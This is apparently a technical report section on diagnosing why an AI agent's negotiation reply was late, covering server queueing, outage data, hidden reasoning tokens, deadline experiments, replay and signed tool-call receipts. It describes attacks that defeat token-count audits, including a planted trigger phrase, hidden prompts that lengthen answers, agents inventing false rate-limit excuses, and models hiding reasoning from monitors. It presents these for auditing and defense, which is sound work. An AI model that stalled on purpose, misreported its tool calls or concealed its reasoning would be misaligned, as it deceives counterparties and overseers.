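W = 1/(μ − λ)

If the average service time is one second, a request takes 2 seconds on average at 50% load, 10 seconds at 90%, and 20 seconds at 95%. A small rise in traffic can therefore double the delay when a server is already busy.

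In this model, the chance that a request takes longer than t seconds is e^(−(μ − λ)t). With an average service time of one second, about 5% of requests take more than 30 seconds at 90% load, even when nothing has failed. At 50% load, only about one request in three million takes that long. Queueing alone could therefore plausibly explain a 30-second delay at 90% load but not at 50%, so the server's load at the time of the delay is much better evidence than its average for the month.

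Tail latency is the response time of the slowest few requests, such as the slowest 1%. It matters more for agents than for a person who sends a single question, because an agent makes several calls in sequence during one turn. If each call has a 1% chance of being slow and the calls are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is slow is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. With 50 calls, it is 39%. In practice, slow calls tend to cluster, because a busy server slows all the requests it receives around the same time. As a result, fewer turns have a slow call than the formula predicts, but those that do often have several.

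### What is different about language-model servers

The servers that run language models process many requests together in a batch, so that the same expensive chips can produce text for many customers at once. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes how this works at Microsoft. Requests pass through a gateway to a load balancer, which checks which servers are healthy, groups requests into batches and caps the number of tokens waiting for processing. The servers then run the model and store intermediate results for each conversation in memory.

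A busy model server can therefore delay a request in two ways. The request may wait for a place in a batch, which lengthens the time to the first token, or it may get a place at once but share the chips with more requests, which makes each token take longer. In the running case, the writing speed was the same in both calls, so there is no sign of crowding, but the first token took 3 seconds longer in the second call. A queue could explain the difference, but so could the second prompt, which was longer because it included the inventory result.

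Requests also differ in size much more than the simple queue model assumes. A long prompt takes more time to process and more memory to store, and it may hold up shorter requests on the same hardware. Two requests sent to the same model in the same second can therefore take very different amounts of time. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists prompt length, answer length, queueing, batching and the network as factors in total response time.

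### Measured delays, errors and outages

Response times can vary widely even when the prompt stays the same. In July 2025, Bian, Yan and colleagues sent the same question to eight models once an hour for five days and capped the answers at 512 tokens (*What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, 2025). Llama-3.1-405B, hosted by Together AI, took between 6.5 and 449.9 seconds to respond, a 69-fold difference. Answer length can't explain this, since 512 tokens take about 6 seconds at 80 tokens a second. The researchers suggest a queue for scarce chips or interference from other work in the same data center, but they could not see inside the provider's systems.

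Other models were much steadier. The standard deviation of response time was 4% of the mean for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 37% for GPT-4o and 135% for Llama-3.1-70B. In September, the team also tested OpenAI's priority service, which costs more. GPT-4o's average response time fell from 9.4 to 5.1 seconds, and response times varied less. These models are now old, and one call an hour is too few to show how often seven-minute delays occur. But the results show that an ordinary request can be delayed that long, and that such a delay is much more surprising on some services than on others.

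Li and colleagues compared companies that host the same openly available models, using data from the last three months of 2025. List prices for the same model tended to cluster, but response times, speeds and error messages differed more between providers. They calculated that choosing among providers could raise DeepSeek-V3.2's average writing speed by about 90% compared with using its developer's own service. They also warn that an interface can return incorrect status codes or empty error messages, so an error code from an unfamiliar provider may not have its documented meaning.

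*Choose Your Agent* reports how often queries to an AI assistant succeeded in a bargaining game. The assistant used Gemini 2.5 Flash, allowed two retries, and succeeded in 99.71% of 2,519 queries. The software handed control back to the human player only seven times. However, the paper also excludes 30 accepted trades from one analysis because an API failure or network dropout had triggered the same kind of fallback, which is hard to reconcile with a total of seven. The success rate counts queries after any retries, so it doesn't show how many first attempts failed. At the assistant's average speed, three attempts fit into one turn, but the slower model that the designers rejected could not have finished a second attempt if the first had run its full length and then failed.

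The best evidence on severe incidents comes from Microsoft, where Ranganathan and colleagues examined all 156 high-severity incidents on one of the company's model-serving platforms from April to June 2025. About 74% produced the code 500, a general server error, and 10% produced 408, a timeout. Only 3% produced 429, the code for too many requests. Rate limits may still often delay agents, because a customer can exceed its quota on an ordinary day without the provider treating it as an incident.

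Ranganathan and colleagues attributed about 60% of the incidents to the software that runs the models and about 20% to infrastructure such as faulty machines. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), also about Microsoft, found that infrastructure was the main cause, but the two studies may define the boundary between software and infrastructure differently. For the seller, both kinds of fault would be infrastructure delay.

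Outages that a provider announces are common enough to make a convenient excuse. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of incidents at 30 AI and cloud providers from January 2025 to October 2026. The table covers incidents that affected developers and lasted between one hour and one day:

| Provider | Incidents | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 303 | 838 |
| OpenAI | 175 | 887 |

Each total is roughly 5% of the hours in the period, though some incidents overlap and many affected only some products or customers. An operator that was late for an unrelated reason could therefore point to an incident about one time in twenty. On the status pages, 95% of the reports gave no cause. Among those that did, the most common causes were a fault at a cloud company the provider depended on (27%), a software or configuration change (20%) and too little capacity (19%).

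### Comparing requests from the same minutes

An incident report covers an hour or more, but the disputed delay lasts only one or two minutes, so it is most useful to compare the agent's request with others that reached the same service at the same time.

In the running case, the first check is whether other customers' lookups also failed around 16:58. If they did, the inventory tool was probably at fault. If only the operator's lookups failed, its quota is the more likely cause. The operator's other lookups can also rule out its quota as the cause. With the bucket described above, an account with no credits at 16:58:26 gets its next one at 16:58:56. If the tool accepted another lookup from the same account at 16:58:40, the bucket wasn't empty, and something else must explain the 30-second wait.

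The comparison works only if the requests are similar. Ranganathan and colleagues found that 96% of the severe incidents affected a single endpoint, so a model's normal performance at one endpoint is little evidence of how it performed at another. The requests should also match in prompt length, service level and, if possible, location. If every similar request was fast, the provider's load becomes a weaker explanation for the late one, though it could still have been slow by chance.

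Some agents send too few requests for a comparison within the same minute. A method Wu used could help here: Wu compared each outage with periods of the same length at the same time of day, either on the preceding few days or on the same weekday in the preceding three weeks, and removed periods that contained another incident. An auditor could compare the operator's requests from 16:58 to 17:00 with those from the same two minutes on earlier days. This would show whether the service is always slow at that hour, in which case the operator could have planned for it.

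If the operator chooses which requests to show, it can leave out the fast ones. The seller needs every request from the period, or at least the provider's total to compare with the number of requests shown.

### What an outsider can check

| Record | Who has it | What the seller can check |
|---|---|---|
| Status pages and outage registries | Public | Whether the provider reported a long incident |
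| Published limits and error codes | Public | Whether the operator's explanation fits the provider's rules |
| Response headers, error messages and retry settings | Operator | Only what the operator shares, which it could have altered |
| The operator's other requests | Operator, and the service that received them | Only what either of them shares |
| The service's log and load at that moment | Tool's owner or model provider | Only what that company agrees to release |
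| The seller's own requests to the same service | Seller | Everything |

Either the operator or a company that has no duty to the seller holds the most detailed records. To learn what the company recorded about even one request, the seller has to get the request's identifier from the operator and then persuade the company to answer.

The seller can collect some evidence without anyone's help if it uses the same model provider. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) measured gateways by sending the same request repeatedly over a short period, to reduce the effect of network changes on the results. A seller could do the same, but only while it waits for a reply, because it can't measure the provider's past speed later. If its own requests took the usual time at 16:59, a general slowdown at the provider would be less likely, although the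 operator's requests may have gone to different servers or run into a quota. The study treats response times only as a supporting signal, since they don't directly show what happens inside a service.

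## How much of the delay did the model itself cause?

In the running case, 55 of the 91 extra seconds come from the second model call, in which the model wrote twelve times as much as usual.

### The time a model call takes

*Mirage* (2026), which proposes a defense against attackers who learn secrets from response times, describes the timing of an answer as the wait for the first token plus the gap before each later one. If F is the time to the first token, n the number of output tokens and g the average time per token, a call takes about:

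T = F + n × g

At 80 tokens a second, g is 0.0125 seconds, so the two calls in the running case took:

- First call: 3 + 1,200 × 0.0125 = 18 seconds
- Second call: 6 + 4,800 × 0.0125 = 66 seconds

Writing therefore took 15 + 60 = 75 of the 129 seconds. In a usual turn it takes 20.

A longer prompt increases F. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) models the processing time for long prompts as growing with the square of their length, so doubling a long prompt could make this part of the wait almost four times as long. The prompt includes the seller's messages, so a seller that sends a very long contract also slows the reply.

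A slow server could also have made the writing take 60 seconds. If the second call had taken that long to write the usual 400 tokens, its speed would have dropped to about seven tokens a second, and the delay would have been caused by the infrastructure rather than the model.

The formula also gives the longest answer that would have met the deadline. Everything except writing the second answer took 69 seconds, which left 51 seconds, enough for 4,080 tokens. The model wrote 720 more. Without the rate-limit error, it could have written 6,960 tokens and still been on time.

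### Other outputs that take time

A model can also delay a reply without writing a long message:

| Output | Where the time goes | What it leaves in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | Tokens the model writes before its visible answer | A late first visible token, and a high count of reasoning tokens if the software records it |
| Extra tool call | The tool's running time and another model call to read the result | One more tool span and one more model-call span |
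| Request to wait | The pause and usually another model call | A span for a timer tool, with the length of the pause if the trace stores the tool's inputs |
| Empty message | The counterparty gets nothing unless the software tries again | A successful model call with no visible text, and no sending step |

A model can't wait 30 seconds without doing anything. *SkillWatermark* (2026), which studied how to hide signals in the timing of an agent's replies, tried instructions such as "wait for x seconds" and "think carefully before answering", but the model kept generating tokens while it was supposed to be waiting. The paper used tools to produce controlled pauses, in one example combining a two-second sleep command with four web searches. A pause the model started should therefore appear in a complete trace as extra tokens or a tool call. If a long gap has neither, the operator's software is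 the more likely cause.

A model may return an empty message because it ended its answer without writing anything, or because it used up the operator's limit on output tokens while still reasoning. Providers usually report why generation stopped, so an operator that stores the reason can tell which happened. The operator also decides whether its software checks for empty messages and asks the model again.

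### Can anyone check the count of hidden tokens?

Suppose 4,400 of the 4,800 tokens in the second answer were hidden reasoning, and the provider sent nothing until the reasoning ended. The trace would show 61 seconds to the first visible token and 5 seconds of writing, which would look like a long queue at the provider. Only the count of reasoning tokens would show that the model had been working.

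Most of a reasoning model's output is normally hidden from the user. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the usage record for a question about the speed of a ship. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 2,950 tokens, of which the user could see only 326. The provider supplied the count of the other 2,624.

Providers charge by the token, so they have a financial reason to overstate the count. In a dispute about delay, an inflated count would make a slow server look like a long-winded model. Researchers have proposed several ways to audit the counts:

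- In *CoIn* (2025), the provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks and commits to them with a tree of hashes. A third-party auditor uses the tree to check the number of tokens, and also checks whether the content is relevant to the answer. This detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts.
- Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict the amount of hidden reasoning from the prompt and the visible answer. In the result they highlight, about 64% of the predictions came within 33% of the true count.
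- A statistical test compares reported counts with the number of tokens that the text should contain. It works only if the user can see the reasoning.

A prediction that is off by 33% is too rough for the running case, because a third of 4,400 tokens takes 18 seconds to write and the reply was only nine seconds late.

All three audits also have a more basic weakness, which is that a dishonest provider can defeat them. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Token Inflation* by playing that provider. Against CoIn, they repeated blocks of honest reasoning, which raised the count by an average of 1,469% without detection. Against the prediction model, which learns from data that the provider supplies, they planted a trigger phrase in 5.2% of the training examples. When the phrase later appeared in an answer, the predicted count rose by an average of 247%. Against the statistical test,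 they slightly understated most counts and greatly overstated a few, for a net inflation of 50.85%.

Hoque and colleagues conclude that an audit can't guarantee honest counts if the provider controls the evidence. They suggest attested hardware, cryptographic proofs of the computation, or re-execution by a third party, but did not build any of these. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns of "call inflation" as well as token inflation in services that run a whole agent and hide its individual steps.

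The operator can measure how long the call took, and the provider can't rewrite that measurement. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) shows that an attacker on the same machine can, after calibration, estimate the length of an answer from the time the model spends generating it. An operator could use the same relationship to check a bill. If the provider reported 9,600 tokens for the second call, the implied speed would be 160 tokens a second, twice that of the first call, and the operator would have good reason to doubt the count.

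Timing alone can establish only the product of n, the number of hidden tokens, and g, the time per token. A model takes 60 seconds to write either 2,400 hidden tokens at 40 a second or 4,800 at 80 a second. A provider could therefore conceal a slowdown from 80 to 40 tokens a second by reporting twice as many tokens as the model wrote.

### A correct count with a hidden cause

Even if the count is right, the provider may have made the model write more. A model stops when it selects a special token that marks the end of the answer. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways a provider could make this token less likely, including a hidden instruction to give fuller explanations. On all four models, each method made answers at least 10.2 times as long on average. The unusual answer in the running case was 12 times as long as normal, so a single hidden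 instruction could plausibly have produced it.

Reading the answer might not reveal the instruction. The researchers had GPT-5.6 judge a sample of the answers, and it rated 97% of those written under the hidden instruction as natural, compared with 98.5% of ordinary ones. An operator could put the same kind of instruction in its own prompt, and the seller would have just as much trouble noticing it.

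Chen, Zhang and colleagues also developed a test for this. The auditor sends each question twice, the second time with a request that encourages a longer answer. A normal service responds with a much longer answer, but a service that already lengthens its answers has less room to add more. The test flagged 7 of 15 services that resell or relay access to OpenAI-type models. The researchers stress that this doesn't prove any of them did it deliberately, because outsiders couldn't inspect how the services were set up. The auditor also judges a service from 20 questions, so the test can't show whether the provider lengthened one disputed answer.

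### Models that lose track of time

A model may also write too much because it doesn't know how little time is left. Sehgal and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this with job-offer negotiations. Two copies of the same model, playing a hiring manager and a candidate, negotiated seven terms such as salary, starting date and location. Each had a secret table of points, and some terms were worth more to one side than the other, so both could gain by trading them. On each turn, an agent wrote a message and could make a proposal, accept the other side's latest proposal, or leave for an alternative worth 4,500 points.

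Each negotiation had a time limit of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. To imitate speech, the software deducted time for each message at a rate of 150 words a minute, a rule explained in the prompts. The main model, GPT-5.1-chat-latest, wrote about 93 words per message, which used 37 seconds. A 240-second negotiation therefore allowed about six messages.

In the control condition, the prompt gave the time limit once, at the start. In the other condition, each incoming message also began with the number of seconds left. Neither agent had access to a clock. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each combination:

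| Time limit | Deals when the prompt gave the limit once | Deals with a countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All | 4% | 32% |

The agents' first offers had almost the same combined value with and without a countdown, and the negotiations were about equally long. But the odds that an agent accepted a given offer were more than six times as high with a countdown.

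The same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations when the limit was five to nine turns rather than a set time in seconds. Poor negotiating alone therefore doesn't explain its failures under time pressure. The comparison is imperfect, as Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge, because a turn limit also removes the penalty for writing long messages.

The simulated speech didn't cause the effect either. Without it, the countdown still raised the deal rate from 1% to 84% at a 30-second limit. In a second, harder scenario, the countdown raised the rate from zero to 3–5% at the longer time limits, which is too few deals to tell much.

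In another test, each message began not with an exact countdown but with a reminder that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should act urgently. This reminder led to more deals than the countdown, although it didn't include the time left. At least part of the problem was that the model didn't act on the deadline even when it had the information to do so.

The countdown made a statistically significant difference in five of the ten model configurations that Sehgal and colleagues tested. GPT-4.1 closed 44.7% of deals without the countdown and 72% with it, while Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off closed about 31% either way. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-8B wrote about 2,500 reasoning tokens before each message, which took so long that it sent only about two messages per negotiation. It closed no deals without the countdown and 3% with it. An operator who turns on reasoning to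 get better offers can therefore lose deals because of the delay.

### The May 2026 follow-ups

In May 2026, the team tested two possible explanations for the benefit of the countdown. The models may have forgotten the deadline, in which case repeating the original time limit on every turn should help. Or they may have been able to track time but didn't do so unless asked. To test the second explanation, the team told the agents to estimate the time used from the number of words so far. The team ran each test alongside new control and countdown groups because the models' results had changed since the original experiments.

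| Model | Added to the prompt | Control | With the addition | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Repeated time limit | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Repeated time limit | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Repeated time limit | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction to estimate time | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Instruction to estimate time | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
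| GPT-5-mini | Instruction to estimate time | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Repeating the limit helped two of the models a little, but much less than the countdown did. The instruction to estimate time helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than the countdown did, so that model could track time when told to. The instruction didn't help GPT-5-mini. Without the simulated speech, it even reduced GPT-5-mini's share of deals from 98% to 21% at the shortest time limit, and the paper doesn't explain why.

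The newest model in these experiments dates from November 2025, so current models may handle deadlines much better. An investigator would do better to test the model the agent used, with and without a countdown, than to assume the agent was unaware of the time just because GPT-5.1-chat-latest often seemed to be.

### Did the model have a clock?

A log used to explain a late reply should therefore show what information the model had about the time. In the running case, the second model call began at 16:59:00, with 60 seconds left. If the prompt included the remaining time, the model had the information it needed to keep its answer short. If the prompt contained only the original offer, with its 120-second limit, the model had no information showing that the inventory lookup had taken 40 seconds instead of 4. The long answer would then be easier to explain as a mistake, although the operator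 could still have told the model to write at length.

A countdown in the prompt wouldn't prove that a delay was deliberate. GPT-5.1-chat-latest failed to close about two-thirds of its deals even with a countdown. The log should include the prompt's exact wording, since a vague call for urgency and a precise countdown had different effects. Traces often leave out the prompt, so the operator may need to store it separately.

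The operator decides whether the model has access to a clock. If the operator didn't provide one and the model then spent a minute writing, the model caused the delay, and arguably the operator did too.

### Replaying the agent's software

Investigators can also check a disputed turn by running it again. Programmers have long used deterministic replay, which records a program's unpredictable inputs, such as incoming messages and random choices, and feeds them back at the same points in a second run. The program then produces the same output, but not necessarily at the same speed. In one test on an ordinary computer, even the time needed to clear four megabytes of memory varied almost threefold.

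In 2014, Chen, Moore and colleagues, in *Detecting Covert Timing Channels with Time-Deterministic Replay*, described a system that also reproduces the timing. They removed or reduced the main causes of variation:

- The program has a processor core to itself, while a second core handles interruptions and communication with other devices.
- The system empties the processor's caches at the start and uses the same physical memory locations each time.
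- It makes every storage operation take as long as the slowest one.
- It performs almost the same operations while recording as while replaying, so that recording doesn't change the speed.

The test replayed 100 one-minute recordings of a file server. In 97% of the replays, the running time was within 1% of the original, and the largest difference was 1.85%. The log grew by only about 20 kilobytes a minute.

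The researchers wanted to catch a compromised server that leaks secrets by slightly delaying its messages. The seller suspects the buyer of something similar. In their hardest test, the server hid one bit of information in every 100 packets. Replay separated the altered traffic from normal traffic perfectly, while four statistical methods couldn't do so reliably.

A similar system could test whether the buyer's software held back a finished reply. If the recorded sending step took 3 seconds and the replayed step took 0.1 seconds, the operator would have to explain the difference. But a replay treats the answers from the inventory tool and the model provider as outside inputs, so it would reproduce the 66-second model call without testing why it took that long. The replay also needs a machine of the same type and a trustworthy copy of the software. Chen, Moore and colleagues say their method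 alone can't prove a discrepancy to a third party, which would require authenticated logs and some independent evidence of time.

The provider couldn't easily replay the model call with the same precision. It would need to reserve identical hardware and recreate all the customer requests that shared the batch. Token selection is also usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce answers of different lengths. Exact replay would require a record of those random selections, which customers don't normally get.

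### Re-running the prompt

Without an exact replay, an investigator can still send the logged prompt to the same model many times and compare the lengths of the answers to see how unusual 4,800 tokens was for that prompt. Tokens are a better measure than seconds because the provider's servers may be faster or slower on the day of the test.

Suppose the investigator runs the prompt 200 times and 60 answers have at least 4,800 tokens. A long answer is then normal for this prompt, and the next step is to find which part of the prompt causes it. The investigator could remove the seller's unusual delivery clause and run the prompt another 200 times. If the typical answer falls to about 400 tokens, the clause explains the length. If it falls only after the investigator removes an instruction from the operator, that instruction explains the length, though the operator may have had a legitimate reason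 for it, such as avoiding errors.

If none of the 200 answers is that long, the true chance of such an answer is probably below 1.5%, because at 1.5% the chance of seeing none in 200 runs would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. The original answer may still have been a rare accident, the provider may have changed the model since then, or the operator may have supplied a different prompt from the one it used.

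An unusually long answer is less suspicious if the agent takes many turns. If one answer in 200 is that long, an agent that takes 1,000 turns a day will produce about five a day. The parties are examining this turn because it was late, so they should expect it to be unusual in some way. It would be more suspicious if the agent's long answers occurred mainly when an offer was about to expire.

The re-run has to use the same reasoning and maximum-length settings and the complete prompt, including the operator's instructions, the earlier messages, the tool result and any countdown. Small differences can matter a lot. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested a method that compares the lengths of new answers with those of old ones. When they added the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", the method raised a false alarm in 26% of tests on average, and in every test for one of the four models.

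It also helps to run the test soon. When Sehgal and colleagues tried to include Qwen3-8B in their May 2026 follow-ups, the company that had hosted it for the original experiments no longer offered it. They switched to another host, couldn't reproduce the earlier results and had to leave the model out. A model's name may therefore not be enough to identify what the agent used, so the log should also record the exact version, host and date.

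Re-runs can connect a long answer to an instruction or a clause, but they can't show why someone wrote it. Written reasoning that sets out a plan to stall would be strong evidence of purpose, but finding no such plan would prove little. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning and are better at controlling what that reasoning reveals when told to.

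## What does a signed tool-call record prove, and who should sign it?

The buyer's operator holds most of the records that would explain the late reply, and it could change them before the seller sees them. A receipt, a signed record of one tool call or message, makes some of those changes detectable. How much this helps the seller depends on who holds the signing key and whether anyone outside the operator's company keeps a copy of the receipt or its hash.

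### From one signature to a witnessed log

Suppose the agent's software signs five records during the late turn, one each for the first model call, the failed inventory lookup, the retry, the second model call and the sending step. If someone without the key changes the failed lookup from 6 seconds to 36, that record's signature no longer matches. But they could delete the record, and the other four signatures would still be valid.

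A hash chain closes this gap. Each record after the first includes the hash of the previous record, and its signature covers that hash too. If someone removes the failed lookup, the hash stored in the retry no longer matches the record before it. Swapping two records or inserting a new one breaks the chain in the same way. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) specifies such a format and gives an example in which changing a user's name from "alice" to "mallory" in the first record invalidates that record's signature and breaks the link from the second record.

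Anyone can cut records off the end of a chain, because no later record refers to them. Farley (2026) points out in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* that the latest record is usually the one an operator would most like to hide. The holder of the signing key can also change a record and re-sign it and everything after it, producing a new chain with no errors. A chain that never leaves the operator's computers therefore protects the seller against an intruder without the key, but not against the operator.

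Giving an outsider the hash of the latest record and the number of records so far remedies both. The operator then can't shorten or rewrite that part of the chain without contradicting what the outsider holds. The seller could be that outsider if the buyer's agent attached the hash and the count to every message. The seller would learn nothing about the contents of the records but could later check that nobody had changed them since the message arrived.

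To check one record against the end of a chain, however, the seller has to see every later record in full, and some of them may contain business secrets. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. For five records, where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings:

- hᵢ = H(0 ‖ recordᵢ)
- h₁₂ = H(1 ‖ h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(1 ‖ h₃ ‖ h₄)
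- h₁₂₃₄ = H(1 ‖ h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)
- root = H(1 ‖ h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅)

The leading 0 or 1 stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. To prove that the failed lookup (record 2) is in the tree, the operator reveals that record and the hashes h₁, h₃₄ and h₅. The seller computes h₂, h₁₂, h₁₂₃₄ and the root, and compares the result with the root it already has. The other four records stay private. For a tree of a million records, the proof needs only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that a newer tree contains an older one unchanged. Farley also uses this construction inside a single receipt, so an operator can reveal one field, such as a duration, and hide the others.

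An operator could still keep two trees and give one root to the seller and another to an auditor. Outside witnesses guard against this by signing the tree's head, which consists of the root and the number of records. Before signing, each witness checks that the new tree contains the last one it signed. If a head needs signatures from three of five witnesses to be accepted, two conflicting heads would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to break the rule and sign both. A transparency log is a public log that only grows and makes later changes detectable.

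| Step | What it newly exposes | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Sign each record | Edits by anyone without the key | Deleted or reordered records |
| Chain the records by hash | Deletion, insertion and reordering within the chain by anyone without the key | Records cut off the end, and a chain that the key holder has rewritten |
| Build a Merkle tree and give its head to an outsider | Later changes to the records it covers, even by the key holder | A different head given to someone else |
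| Have witnesses sign the head | Two versions of the history, unless enough witnesses cooperate | False entries signed at the time |

None of these steps exposes a false entry that the operator signed at the time, such as a rate-limit error that never happened. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states this limit explicitly. The design assumes that the programs that run the agent and log its activity can be trusted, and its hashes cover only what those programs recorded. A call the agent never made leaves no receipt.

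The seller also needs to know whose key it is checking. An operator could generate a new key, sign an invented history and put the matching public key in the receipt. The signature check would still succeed. Farley therefore requires the checking software to get the public key from an independent source. The parties could exchange keys before they start negotiating.

### A receipt for the failed lookup

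xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, proposes a receipt format that records both how long a call took and how it failed. It is an Internet-Draft, a kind of proposal that anyone can submit to the IETF, and not an adopted standard. For the inventory tool's rate-limit error, the agent's software would fill it in like this, with an invented date:

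| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `formatVersion` | 1 | Version of the format |
| `agentDid` | Identifier of the buyer's agent | Who made the call |
| `callerDid` | Identifier of the buyer's company | Who gave the agent the task |
| `toolName` | `inventory_lookup` | Name of the tool |
| `taskHash` | 64 hexadecimal digits | Hash of the query |
| `resultHash` | `e3b0c442…` | Hash of an empty string, because the call returned no stock figures |
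| `success` | `false` | Whether the call succeeded |
| `latencyMs` | 6000 | Milliseconds from the start of the call to its end |
| `failureType` | `error` | Type of failure |
| `timestamp` | `2026-12-01T16:58:26.000Z` | When the call ended |
| `signature` | 128 hexadecimal digits | Signature of the agent's software |
| `callerSignature` | 128 hexadecimal digits, or absent | Optional signature of the buyer's company |

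The format has only three failure types: `timeout`, `validation` (the input or output had the wrong form) and `error` for everything else. Rate-limit errors, outages and crashes all fall under `error`. The operator could define its own value, such as `rate_limit`, but other parties' software must treat an unfamiliar value as `error`. The operator also sets the time limit that separates a timeout from an ordinary error. The recommended default is 30 seconds, but with a 5-second limit, the same call could be recorded as a `timeout`.

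The successful retry would have its own receipt, with a latency of 4,000 milliseconds and an end time of 16:59:00. Subtracting the latency gives a start time of 16:58:56, which shows a 30-second wait after the first attempt. If the software instead treated the whole lookup as one call, the receipt would show a success after 40,000 milliseconds. The failure type would have to be empty, so the rate-limit error would be missing from the receipt, as it can be from a trace.

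The query's hash could help the seller more than the operator expects. xkumakichi warns that a hash doesn't keep a guessable input secret, because anyone can hash a guess and compare the two hashes. The seller knows which goods it offered, so it might be able to reconstruct the query and confirm that the lookup concerned those goods.

The tool's name is weaker evidence, because a receipt can't distinguish two providers or versions of a tool with the same name. xkumakichi lists this among the format's known limitations. An operator could build a slow stand-in for the real inventory tool, call it `inventory_lookup` and collect receipts that accurately record its delays. The receipt also has no field for the key that signed it, so if the operator later removes that key from its public list, a genuine receipt may become impossible to check.

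The receipt also doesn't tie the lookup to this negotiation. If the operator uses one identifier for many agents, the operator could present a genuine error that another agent encountered at 16:58. Hu and colleagues tested a similar substitution, in which an attacker moves genuine evidence from one claim or run to another. The check caught 18% of the swapped claims when the evidence and the log of the run were separate, and 99% when one hash covered the claim, the evidence and the run together. The buyer's agent could create a similar link by including the hash of the seller's offer in every receipt it signs during the turn.

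### What the second signature confirms

In the XAIP format, the caller is the party that gave the agent its task, here the buyer's company. The agent's software writes the receipt and sends it to the caller, which can sign the same text. xkumakichi recommends that the caller first check that the receipt names it correctly and that it really assigned this task. Neither check covers timing, and the caller didn't see the query leave or the error come back, so it could honestly sign without knowing whether the call took 6 seconds or 1. xkumakichi therefore specifies that the second signature does not by itself imply that the caller checked the latency, the failure type or the result.

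A caller that timed the task could add some evidence. If it assigned the lookup at 16:58:19 and learned of the error at 16:58:27, the call can't have taken more than 8 seconds. But this only helps the seller if the caller is independent. In the running case, the buyer's company may also be the operator, so both signatures could come from the same company. Separate companies could also agree to sign a false receipt.

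The `timestamp` field is also only the signer's claim, so xkumakichi and Sahu both recommend an external timestamp when the parties need to verify the time.

### External timestamps

The usual way to timestamp a record follows RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001. The operator sends a hash of the record to a timestamping service, which adds the time from its own clock and signs the two together. The service never receives the record itself. Its signature proves that the record existed by that time, but the record could be much older.

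A record shows that it was created after a given time only if it includes something nobody could have known before then. Suppose the seller's offer reached the buyer at 16:58:00, the receipt for the failed lookup contained the offer's hash, and a timestamping service signed the receipt's hash at 16:58:27. Unless the operator had predicted the offer's exact text, someone must have created the receipt within those 27 seconds.

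A timestamp from 16:58:27 would rule out an excuse invented after the deadline. At that point the agent could still have replied in time, and the model hadn't started its long answer. But an operator that planned to stall from the beginning could have written a false error at 16:58:26 and obtained the timestamp a second later. The timestamp also doesn't confirm that the lookup took 6 seconds.

External timestamps would be stronger evidence of when the reply was ready, because the operator couldn't make a late reply look on time by editing its trace. If the parties had agreed that every reply needs one, the operator couldn't have obtained a timestamp from before the deadline, because the model didn't finish the text until 17:00:06.

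With a hash chain, one timestamp on the latest record covers all the earlier ones, which saves requests to the timestamping service but is less precise. A single timestamp at the end of the turn would show only that the receipt for the failed lookup existed by 17:00:09, so the receipt could have been invented after the deadline. A transparency log can serve the same purpose as a timestamping service, since it records when each entry arrived. Farley reports a working proof of concept that submits receipts to Rekor, a public log run by the Sigstore project.

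### Receipts signed on the operator's side

Receipts are easiest to create in the agent's own software, where they can be useful even if the seller never sees them. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, uses them to catch models that misreport their own tool calls. The runtime (the software that runs the agent) makes each call and uses a key that the model never sees to create a receipt. If the model then drafts a message telling the seller that the inventory system returned nothing, but the receipt shows a successful lookup, the runtime can flag the false excuse before the message is sent. In a test with 1,800 constructed scenarios, the method caught 91% of the false statements, raised false alarms in 4% of the clean scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds per response.

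These receipts would be much less convincing to the seller. They use an HMAC, a code that the runtime computes from the record and a secret key. Checking the code requires the same key that creates it, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. The paper's formula also leaves out the call's duration field, so someone could change 6,000 milliseconds to 36,000 without invalidating the code.

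A more secure arrangement puts the key in a separate program, called a proxy, that passes messages between the agent and the tool. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a proxy that signs receipts for four outcomes: success, an error reported by the tool, a rejection before the tool ran, and a crash during the call. In a test of 40 calls, 10 for each outcome, every logged receipt passed the integrity checks, and the key never reached the tools that the proxy started. In a separate test of 200 signed receipts, the software detected every alteration.

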